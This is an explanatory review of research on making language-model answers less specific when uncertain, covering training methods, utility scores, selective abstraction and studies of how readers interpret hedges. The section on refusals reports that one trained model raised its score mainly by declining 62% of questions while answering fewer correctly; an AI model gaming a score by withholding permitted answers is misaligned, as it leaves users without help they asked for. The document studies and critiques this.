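A coarser answer covers a set of possible answers. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme build coarser answers from such sets. They sample 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they add the ones closest to it until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set but not the others. In their example, the question is which city is the largest in the United States,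 and a set with Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago becomes "a coastal city".

"Los Angeles or New York" would have been much more informative, because a list includes only the answers in the set, while a coarser answer that covers them all usually covers many other things too.

The main objection to less specific answers is that they can be correct while telling the reader very little. Jiang and colleagues report that the open model Llama 3 8B could beat GPT-4o's factual accuracy on SimpleQA by being less specific. Their grader did not penalise generality, so the comparison does not show that Llama's answers were more useful. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the answer "Kyiv" was wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. The researchers also measured how much information the answers gave, and it fell steadily as accuracy rose.

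### Training models to choose the level of detail

DRAG needs many samples for every question. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh reported an attempt to train models to give the right level of detail in a single reply. They worked with four open models of increasing size: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). Most of the training questions asked when and where well-known people were born or died. For each question and model, the researchers did the following:

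1. Sample 20 answers.
2. Find the most specific date or place that at least 16 of them support.
3. Rewrite the model's own answers to give that date or place and nothing more specific.
4. If at least 16 answers are usable but they share no value, make "I don't know" the target.
5. Train the model on the results.

These targets depend only on agreement among samples, so the model can learn a false answer. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, and so did the trained model, but he was born in 1893.

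For other kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation, the researchers used a recognition test. A model passed a level of detail if it assigned the correct answer at that level a higher probability than any of 20 wrong answers of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. The training target was the most specific level the model passed, as long as it had also passed every coarser level. This test supplied only 69 to 85 examples per model, most of them at the coarsest level, and they received 5% of the weight in training.

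A check on the smallest model, LFM, suggests that the agreement rule matters. When the researchers trained it on its own single answers, rewritten in the same style but at their original level of detail, it did slightly worse than before the training. Training on the agreed values raised its accuracy on dates from 14% to 58%.

### How the utility score handles vague answers

Ellinger and Groh's utility score gives a correct answer more credit the more it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they assume that the reader starts with a range of 1,000 years, and they treat one day as the finest possible answer:

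value of a correct answer = log(1,000 / years left open) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

"1879" narrows the date to one year, so if correct it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.539. A correct century scores only 0.180, a correct month 0.733 and a correct day 1. Any wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is, and "I don't know" scores 0.

These values determine when adding a detail raises the expected score. If a model is certain of the year and has a probability q of being right about the day, the full date has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This exceeds the 0.539 for giving only the year if q is above about 0.77. A vaguer answer needs a higher chance of being right to score better on average than "I don't know", with a threshold of 85% for a century and 65% for a year.

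The formula also applies to the bridge example, in which a model answered 1908 twelve times, 1912 six times and 1920 twice. Suppose again that each answer's frequency matches its chance of being right.

| Reply | Value if correct | Chance of being correct | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1908" | 0.539 | 60% | −0.08 |
| "1908 or 1912" | 0.485 | 90% | 0.34 |
| "Between 1900 and 1909" | 0.360 | 60% | −0.18 |
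| "Early in the twentieth century" | 0.266 | 100% | 0.27 |
| "In the twentieth century" | 0.180 | 100% | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | – | 0 |

The list's value comes from extending the formula to count two possible years as two years left open. The list scores best under this extension, although Ellinger and Groh's own scoring would give it −1. Under the rule of 16 in 20, the model would learn to say "in the twentieth century", because no single year or decade has enough support and the training skips levels such as "early in the century". A fixed hierarchy handles this case badly because 1908 and 1912 are close together but fall in different decades.

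The score's main weakness is that it does not account for differences in what readers already know. Someone who asks about a modern bridge learns nothing from "in the twentieth century", but that answer still scores 0.180. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a uniform starting range and a fixed penalty leave out these differences.

### Results for dates and places

The researchers tested the models on people who were not in the training data. They compared training against DRAG and against a prompt that asked for a broader answer whenever the model was unsure of the details. They also compared it against a fixed-level baseline, which reduces any answer more specific than a set level, such as the year or the country, to that level. For each model, they chose the level that scored best on the test questions themselves, which gave this baseline an advantage. The table shows average utility multiplied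 by 100.

| Model and topic | Original | Prompt | DRAG | Fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.52 | −74.44 | −35.76 | 3.40 | 3.49 |
| LFM, places | −34.13 | −33.46 | −34.68 | −7.80 | 9.54 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.83 | −20.39 | −32.64 | 15.04 | 29.59 |
| Ministral, places | −11.97 | −25.20 | 16.58 | −4.04 | 4.83 |
| Qwen, dates | 19.98 | 21.63 | 36.11 | 29.25 | 37.50 |
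| Qwen, places | −19.29 | −17.32 | 18.00 | −7.79 | 12.46 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.63 | 7.35 | 20.02 | 29.85 | 15.52 |
| Gemma, places | 19.21 | 33.03 | 19.73 | 19.21 | 16.52 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both topics. Qwen's score on dates nearly doubled, although its lead over DRAG is small enough that it could be due to chance. But the trained model needed only one answer per question, while DRAG needed 20 samples.

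The fixed-level baseline tests whether a model has learned when to be vague or has just become vaguer. It also shows that accuracy alone is misleading, because cutting LFM's dates down to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87% but gave a utility of only 3.40. The three smaller trained models beat the baseline in all six comparisons. Three of those leads, LFM's and Qwen's on places and Ministral's on dates, are too large to attribute to chance.

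Gemma did better with methods that needed no training. The prompt gave it twice the trained model's utility on places, and cutting its dates down to the year gave it nearly twice the trained model's utility on dates. The 16-in-20 rule may have been too lenient for Gemma, whose samples often agreed on a wrong date. On a separate set of questions, requiring all 20 samples to agree raised the average utility of its training targets for dates from 26.37 to 35.66. The researchers did not retrain the model under the stricter rule.

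### Coarser answers or more refusals?

A model can raise its utility by refusing to answer, since a refusal scores 0 and an error −1. Ellinger and Groh also report the scores without the penalty for errors. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, which includes replies that the software could not evaluate. The remaining replies that are not correct must be refusals or other replies with no answer.

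| Model and topic | Correct, before and after training | Wrong, before and after training | No answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14%, 56% | 86%, 14% | 30% |
| LFM, places | 31%, 48% | 65%, 8% | 44% |
| Ministral, dates | 38%, 69% | 61%, 10% | 20% |
| Ministral, places | 44%, 32% | 56%, 6% | 62% |
| Qwen, dates | 61%, 70% | 39%, 19% | 10% |
| Qwen, places | 40%, 65% | 59%, 18% | 17% |
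| Gemma, dates | 50%, 63% | 48%, 36% | 2% |
| Gemma, places | 59%, 61% | 40%, 39% | 0% |

Ministral's improvement on places came entirely from refusals, since it declined to answer 62% of the questions and gave fewer correct answers than before. The results for dates are better evidence that coarser answers help, because all four models gave more correct answers. Refusals also complicate the comparison with the fixed-level baseline, which can only shorten answers, not withdraw them.

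Without the penalty, training lowered the scores for places in all four models, and Qwen's score for dates fell from 58.98 to 57.00. In these cases, whether training helps depends on how much a user minds a wrong answer.

### Coarser answers to other questions

Ellinger and Groh also tested the four models on SimpleQA, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and on kinds of question they had left out of training, such as who wrote a book. For each set, they compared the quarter of questions on which the original model had been least confident with the quarter on which it had been most confident, estimating confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer. To decide which answers were coarser, they used a judge model and, separately, a combination of word count and the measure introduced in *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026).

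On every dataset, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer than the original when confidence had been low. According to the judge model, the odds of a coarser answer were between 1.3 times as high (LFM on SimpleQA) and 11.3 times as high (Qwen on the left-out questions). The pattern remained after adjusting for the length and specificity of the original answers, although some of the adjusted results on TruthfulQA could be due to chance. The adjustment was needed because low-confidence answers might have been more specific to begin with, which would have left more room to shorten them.

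Giving less specific answers at the right times did not always improve the answers overall. On the held-out questions, the researchers ranked a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, they preferred the more specific one. The trained versions of the three smaller models won far more often than they lost against the originals. Qwen's trained version won 39% of its comparisons and lost 12%. Gemma's won 14% and lost 47%, mainly because it gave wrong answers where the original declined to answer.

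Under the same rule, an empty answer can do well when errors are the main concern. The researchers compared the models with stock replies such as "It was written by an author", which they counted as always correct. The stock replies beat every model, trained or not, more often than they lost to it. More than a third of the trained Qwen's correct answers were no more specific than the stock reply. But training increased the share of answers that were both correct and more specific than the stock reply in all four models. That share rose from 7% to 33% for LFM and from 25% to 32% for Gemma.

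### Selective abstraction in long texts

A biography or a long explanation contains many claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, adjust each claim separately, a method they call selective abstraction:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Write a series of less specific versions of each claim.
3. Keep the most specific version that reaches a chosen level of confidence, or drop the claim if none does.
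4. Combine the remaining claims into a new text.

In an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, "1.1 million videos" became "more than one million videos".

To measure how much information survives, the researchers count how many people or things fit each claim:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores 0.

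The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions about a wide range of subjects. They summarized error rates across different amounts of retained information in a single score, which was 10% to 36% lower for selective abstraction than for deleting doubtful claims. Selective abstraction also did better than a version of DRAG adapted to long texts. When the two methods retained the same amount of information, DRAG's error rate was higher by an average of 16 percentage points on biographies and 26 on the questions.

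High thresholds can also remove useful content. One user asked why a friend had not replied to messages after an argument. The original answer listed several possibilities, including that the friend was upset or busy. The edited answer kept the advice to give the friend some space but reduced those possibilities to "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion". The original list was more helpful, and it already made clear that the reason was uncertain.

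Goren and colleagues also checked whether the edited texts were more useful, using three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare 100 pairs of original and edited answers without labels showing which was which. The edited answer won 58 times, lost 21 times and tied 21 times. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the edited answers won only 3 of 20 comparisons, lost 12 and tied 5. In many of the losses, the original was about as accurate and gave more detail. Twenty pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense because an accurate model has fewer errors to remove and more correct detail to lose.

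Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found that less specific claims played a similarly limited role with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Their system checks each claim against evidence, then keeps it, makes it less specific or deletes it. A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its less specific form. A deleted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. The 0.6 applies however vague the claim becomes, so this scoring penalizes vagueness less than a score based on information would.

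Over 11,705 claims, the average score was 0.846 without editing, 0.902 when the system could only delete claims, and 0.913 when it could also make them less specific. The published totals imply that the full system made only about 260 claims (roughly 2%) less specific. The evidence supported 92% of GPT-5.4's original claims, so few needed changing.

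## How readers understand hedges and alternatives

Decisiveness is meant to be a reader's estimate, but most faithfulness studies use a judge model's estimate instead. Studies of actual readers show that people agree fairly well on the average meaning of common hedges, although individuals can differ by 20 points or more. Almost all of this evidence concerns hedges, so researchers still largely have to assume how decisive readers find a list of alternatives or a less specific answer.

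### The numbers readers give to hedges

In the simplest studies, people turn a phrase into a number from 0 to 100. Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about 17 phrases. Kucharski (2026), in *CAPphrase*, collected ratings of 19 phrases from 5,174 people who took an online quiz. The quiz figures below come from Thimons's (2026) analysis of that data in *Tidy Tuesday*.

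| Phrase | 2019 survey: median (middle half) | 2026 quiz: mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 95 (90–98) | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
| "Highly likely" | 90 (80–95) | 85.3 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
| "Likely" | 70 (65–75) | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| "Probable" | 70 (60–75) | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| "Realistic possibility" | Not asked | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
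| "About even" | 50 (50–50) | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| "Might happen" | Not asked | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| "Unlikely" | 20 (10–30) | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 |

The two groups gave similar typical values. The vaguest phrases were in the middle of the scale: "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all averaged about 40, with standard deviations of 17 or 18. "Realistic possibility" was the vaguest of all, although British intelligence analysts officially define it as a 40–50% chance, according to Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

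In the 2019 survey, 86% of the answers were round numbers ending in 0 or 5, so a difference of two or three points between phrases means little.

Eikema and colleagues based their scale of hedges on *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 35 phrases from 21 articles. Average estimates ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. For 29 of the phrases, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. In one study that Vogel and colleagues cite, individual estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

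They also cite evidence that each person uses such phrases consistently, and that 23 phrases kept roughly the same order in British, Greek and Malaysian samples, though the numbers assigned to them differed considerably. This evidence therefore gives more support to a scale that only ranks hedges than to one that assigns each a number.

### How the reading of "likely" changes a score

Readers commonly take "likely" to mean a probability of 0.6 or of 0.8. The table shows how faithful an answer such as "It was likely 1908" is under each reading.

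| Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness if "likely" means 0.6 | Faithfulness if "likely" means 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The score of a single answer can shift by 0.2 in either direction, but some of these shifts cancel out over a whole dataset. If a model wrote "likely" in every answer and its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its cMFG would be 0.74 under the first reading and 0.66 under the second. That difference of 0.08 is about as large as the gain Liu and colleagues got from their best prompting strategies, compared with simply asking the model to hedge.

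Scoring a reply by its average reading can also overstate how faithful it is for individual readers. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7, and half of all readers take "likely" to mean 0.6 while the other half take it to mean 0.8. The average reading matches the model's confidence, so the reply scores 1.00. But every reader is off by 0.1, so scoring the reply separately for each reader would give 0.90. The average of the readers' gaps is never smaller than the gap for the average reading, so faithfulness scores based on average ratings are an upper limit on how well a reply informs individual readers on average.

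### Whether readers act on hedges

Two experiments from 2024 measured how people respond to hedged answers. Both used wording from chatbots of 2023, when fewer people had much experience with them, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as confident ones. This supports the usual practice of giving an unhedged claim a decisiveness close to 1.

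The support is only approximate, because a decision to rely on an answer doesn't show exactly how likely the person thinks it is to be right. In a later version of the task, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked it up. If p is the chance that the answer is right, relying on it scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Participants should therefore rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, whether they give it a 55% chance of being right or a 99% chance.

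This version had 50 rounds with feedback and a new group of 25 people for each condition. When hedges always marked wrong answers and confident wording always marked right ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% afterwards, even though the wording was by then always reliable. In a third group, the AI instead hedged five right answers, and accuracy later rose from 66% to 98%.

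Overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive hedging. However, the groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably raised the accuracy figures.

Readers can make good use of hedges and still dislike them. Developers train models on human preferences using datasets in which people have compared pairs of texts. Zhou and colleagues examined such datasets and found that annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on this data gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training a model to maximise such scores would discourage it from hedging.

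### "I'm not sure, but" in answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a larger experiment with complete answers. Each of 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers, half of which were wrong, from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot.

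In two of the groups, the AI hedged half of its answers, chosen regardless of whether they were right. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Measure | No AI | Plain answers only | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
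| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers on all four measures, while impersonal hedges did not on any. A direct comparison of the two hedge groups found a significant difference only in willingness to use the AI, so the results do not establish that first-person hedges work better overall.

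Comparisons within each group suggest the opposite. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell from 84.7% for plain answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. Among those who saw first-person hedges, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that hedges reduce reliance, but it does not establish which kind reduces it more.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants then answered correctly.

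| Hedge | AI right: plain answer | AI right: hedged answer | AI wrong: plain answer | AI wrong: hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. People who saw a hedged wrong answer still did worse than those with no AI, who got 64.7% of the same questions right. A faithful model whose consistency tracked its accuracy should offer a better trade-off than in this experiment, because it would hedge wrong answers more often than right ones.

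### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Research on human speakers suggests that whether a hedge uses "I" or "it" affects what readers think of the speaker more than what they think of the claim. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, had 256 French speakers read three football predictions that began with either "I am" or "It is", followed by "very uncertain", "not certain" or "almost certain". The pronoun did not detectably change the probability readers inferred from the prediction, but they judged the "it" versions more informative and more often based on statistics.

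In a second experiment with 81 students, readers thought an expert knew more after saying "I am" than after saying "It is", but thought a novice knew more after saying "It is".

Juanchich and colleagues tested predictions by people, so the result may not carry over to chatbots, which readers might treat as experts, novices or neither. If it does, a decisiveness score will miss part of what a hedge conveys, because the score records only the probability. Two replies with the same faithfulness score could then leave readers with different views of the source.

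Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% against 41.3%). When a fact is well established but the model is unsure of it, "I'm not sure" may therefore give a more accurate impression than "It's not clear", which can suggest that nobody knows. Some participants had other explanations, such as the AI avoiding liability or trying to seem human. A reader who takes a hedge as a routine disclaimer has little reason to trust the claim less.

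### Readers of different languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the task that used the opening words of replies, this time with bilingual readers. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people saw 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. Using the same people for both languages makes it less likely that differences between groups explain the results.

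The researchers also asked GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in each language and counted how often its confident answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the share of confident openings that readers relied on.

| Language | Readers' reliance on confident wording | Errors among GPT-4o's confident answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
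| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds confident, but it does not account for how often GPT-4o sounds confident. GPT-4o did so in 53% of its German answers and 42% of its English ones, so the gap between the two languages is wider when measured across all answers.

Readers relied more on answers with certainty or uncertainty markers in Japanese than in English, and this held for every kind of marker, including hedges. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its markers expressed weak certainty. Rathi and colleagues argue that people give hedges less weight in a language where hedging is normal. If so, a table of how English readers interpret hedges would overstate how much doubt a Japanese hedge conveys.

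In 2026, Terranova and colleagues published ratings of 560 hedged answers, 80 in each of seven languages. They asked ten people per language for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each answer, and kept seven to ten sets of ratings per language after attention checks. The average range was 0.39 to 0.61 in English, 0.34 to 0.60 in Japanese and 0.39 to 0.68 in Hindi. Even a single reader, then, typically understands a hedge as a range of confidence more than 0.2 wide, which a single decisiveness value cannot represent.

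To preserve this vagueness, the researchers fitted a curve over the values from 0 to 1 for each answer. If rater i gave the range from lᵢ to uᵢ, and F(x) is the share of the curve below x, they chose the curve that maximised:

sum over raters of log(F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ))

The sum is highest when the curve lies inside every rater's range. If one rater gives 0.5 to 0.8 and another gives 0.6 to 0.9, the best curve lies almost entirely between 0.6 and 0.8, which is narrower than either range. The method can therefore understate how vague a hedge is when raters broadly agree.

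Some results differed by language. Japanese raters gave lower values to highly confident answers than raters in most other languages did, while Italian and Hindi raters gave higher values to the least confident ones. Each language had its own raters and its own model-written sentences, so the differences could come from the raters or the sentences.

The Japanese result may be compatible with the finding that Japanese readers rely more on confident wording, because Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on it. A reader can think that a speaker sounds cautious and still believe the claim. Neither study directly measures decisiveness, which concerns the reader's belief that the claim is true.

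Terranova and colleagues then used the ratings to interpret hedges from 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On questions with four options, some hedges conveyed less than 25% confidence, which is the chance that a random guess is correct. Perceived confidence can therefore be too low as well as too high, and asking a model to hedge does not ensure that readers will correctly infer its internal confidence.

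### How readers might divide belief between alternatives

The experiments by Kim, Zhou, Rathi, Terranova and their colleagues tested either replies with one answer or only the opening words of a reply, so they do not show what a reader believes after seeing "1908 or 1912". Yona and colleagues' instructions give each half of an either-or sentence a decisiveness of 0.5, but this value comes from a worked example, not from readers' ratings. Kirchhof and colleagues' raters also saw the model's sampled answers, so they were not reading a list on its own.

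Even odds are a reasonable guess, but a reader might give more weight to the first option or suspect that both are wrong. The table shows how three possible readings would affect the bridge example, where the model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 1908 and 0.3 to 1912.

| Reader's belief | Score of "1908 or 1912" | Score of "1912 or 1908" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in each year | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 in the first year, 0.4 in the second | 0.95 | 0.75 |
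| 0.4 in each year, 0.2 in some other year | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Putting the more likely year first improves the score by 0.20 without adding a hedge if readers favour the first option; otherwise the order makes no difference. Researchers could find out whether readers do this by showing them the same list in both orders and asking for the probability of each year and of "neither". They could also ask how competent the model seemed, to find out whether lists reduce readers' trust in it.

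Hedges inside a list are harder to interpret than hedges on their own. The surveys asked about one event at a time, but in a list, "most likely" may mean only "likelier than the other options". With three options, that could be any probability above one third. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) makes a similar objection to official scales that define an "even chance" as 50%. In a large raffle where every player has one ticket, all players have an even chance of winning, but that chance is far below 50%.

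### Ranges and less specific answers

The closest evidence on coarser answers comes from psychological research on numerical ranges, which Teigen reviews. A forecaster can say that sea level will rise by 40 to 60 centimetres or by 20 to 80. The wider range is more likely to be right, but people judge credibility and expertise by the width of a range, and a precise statement suggests an expert as long as the precision is plausible.

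This could work against a model that becomes less specific when it is unsure. Readers might trust "1908" more than "early in the twentieth century", even if the model had guessed the year and was certain of the period. But the research concerns ranges given by human speakers. A range such as 20 to 80 centimetres makes the uncertainty obvious, whereas a chatbot's "1879" does not. Readers treat plain answers as confident, so they would probably treat a plain coarser answer as confident too. That would justify a decisiveness near 1, though this is inferred from studies of other replies.

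Less specific wording can also change the impression an answer gives. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout, although both could describe the same event. When Goren and colleagues' system changed "1.1 million videos" to "more than one million videos", the new claim was safer but may have sounded more impressive. A score based only on whether the broader claim is true would not reflect this difference.
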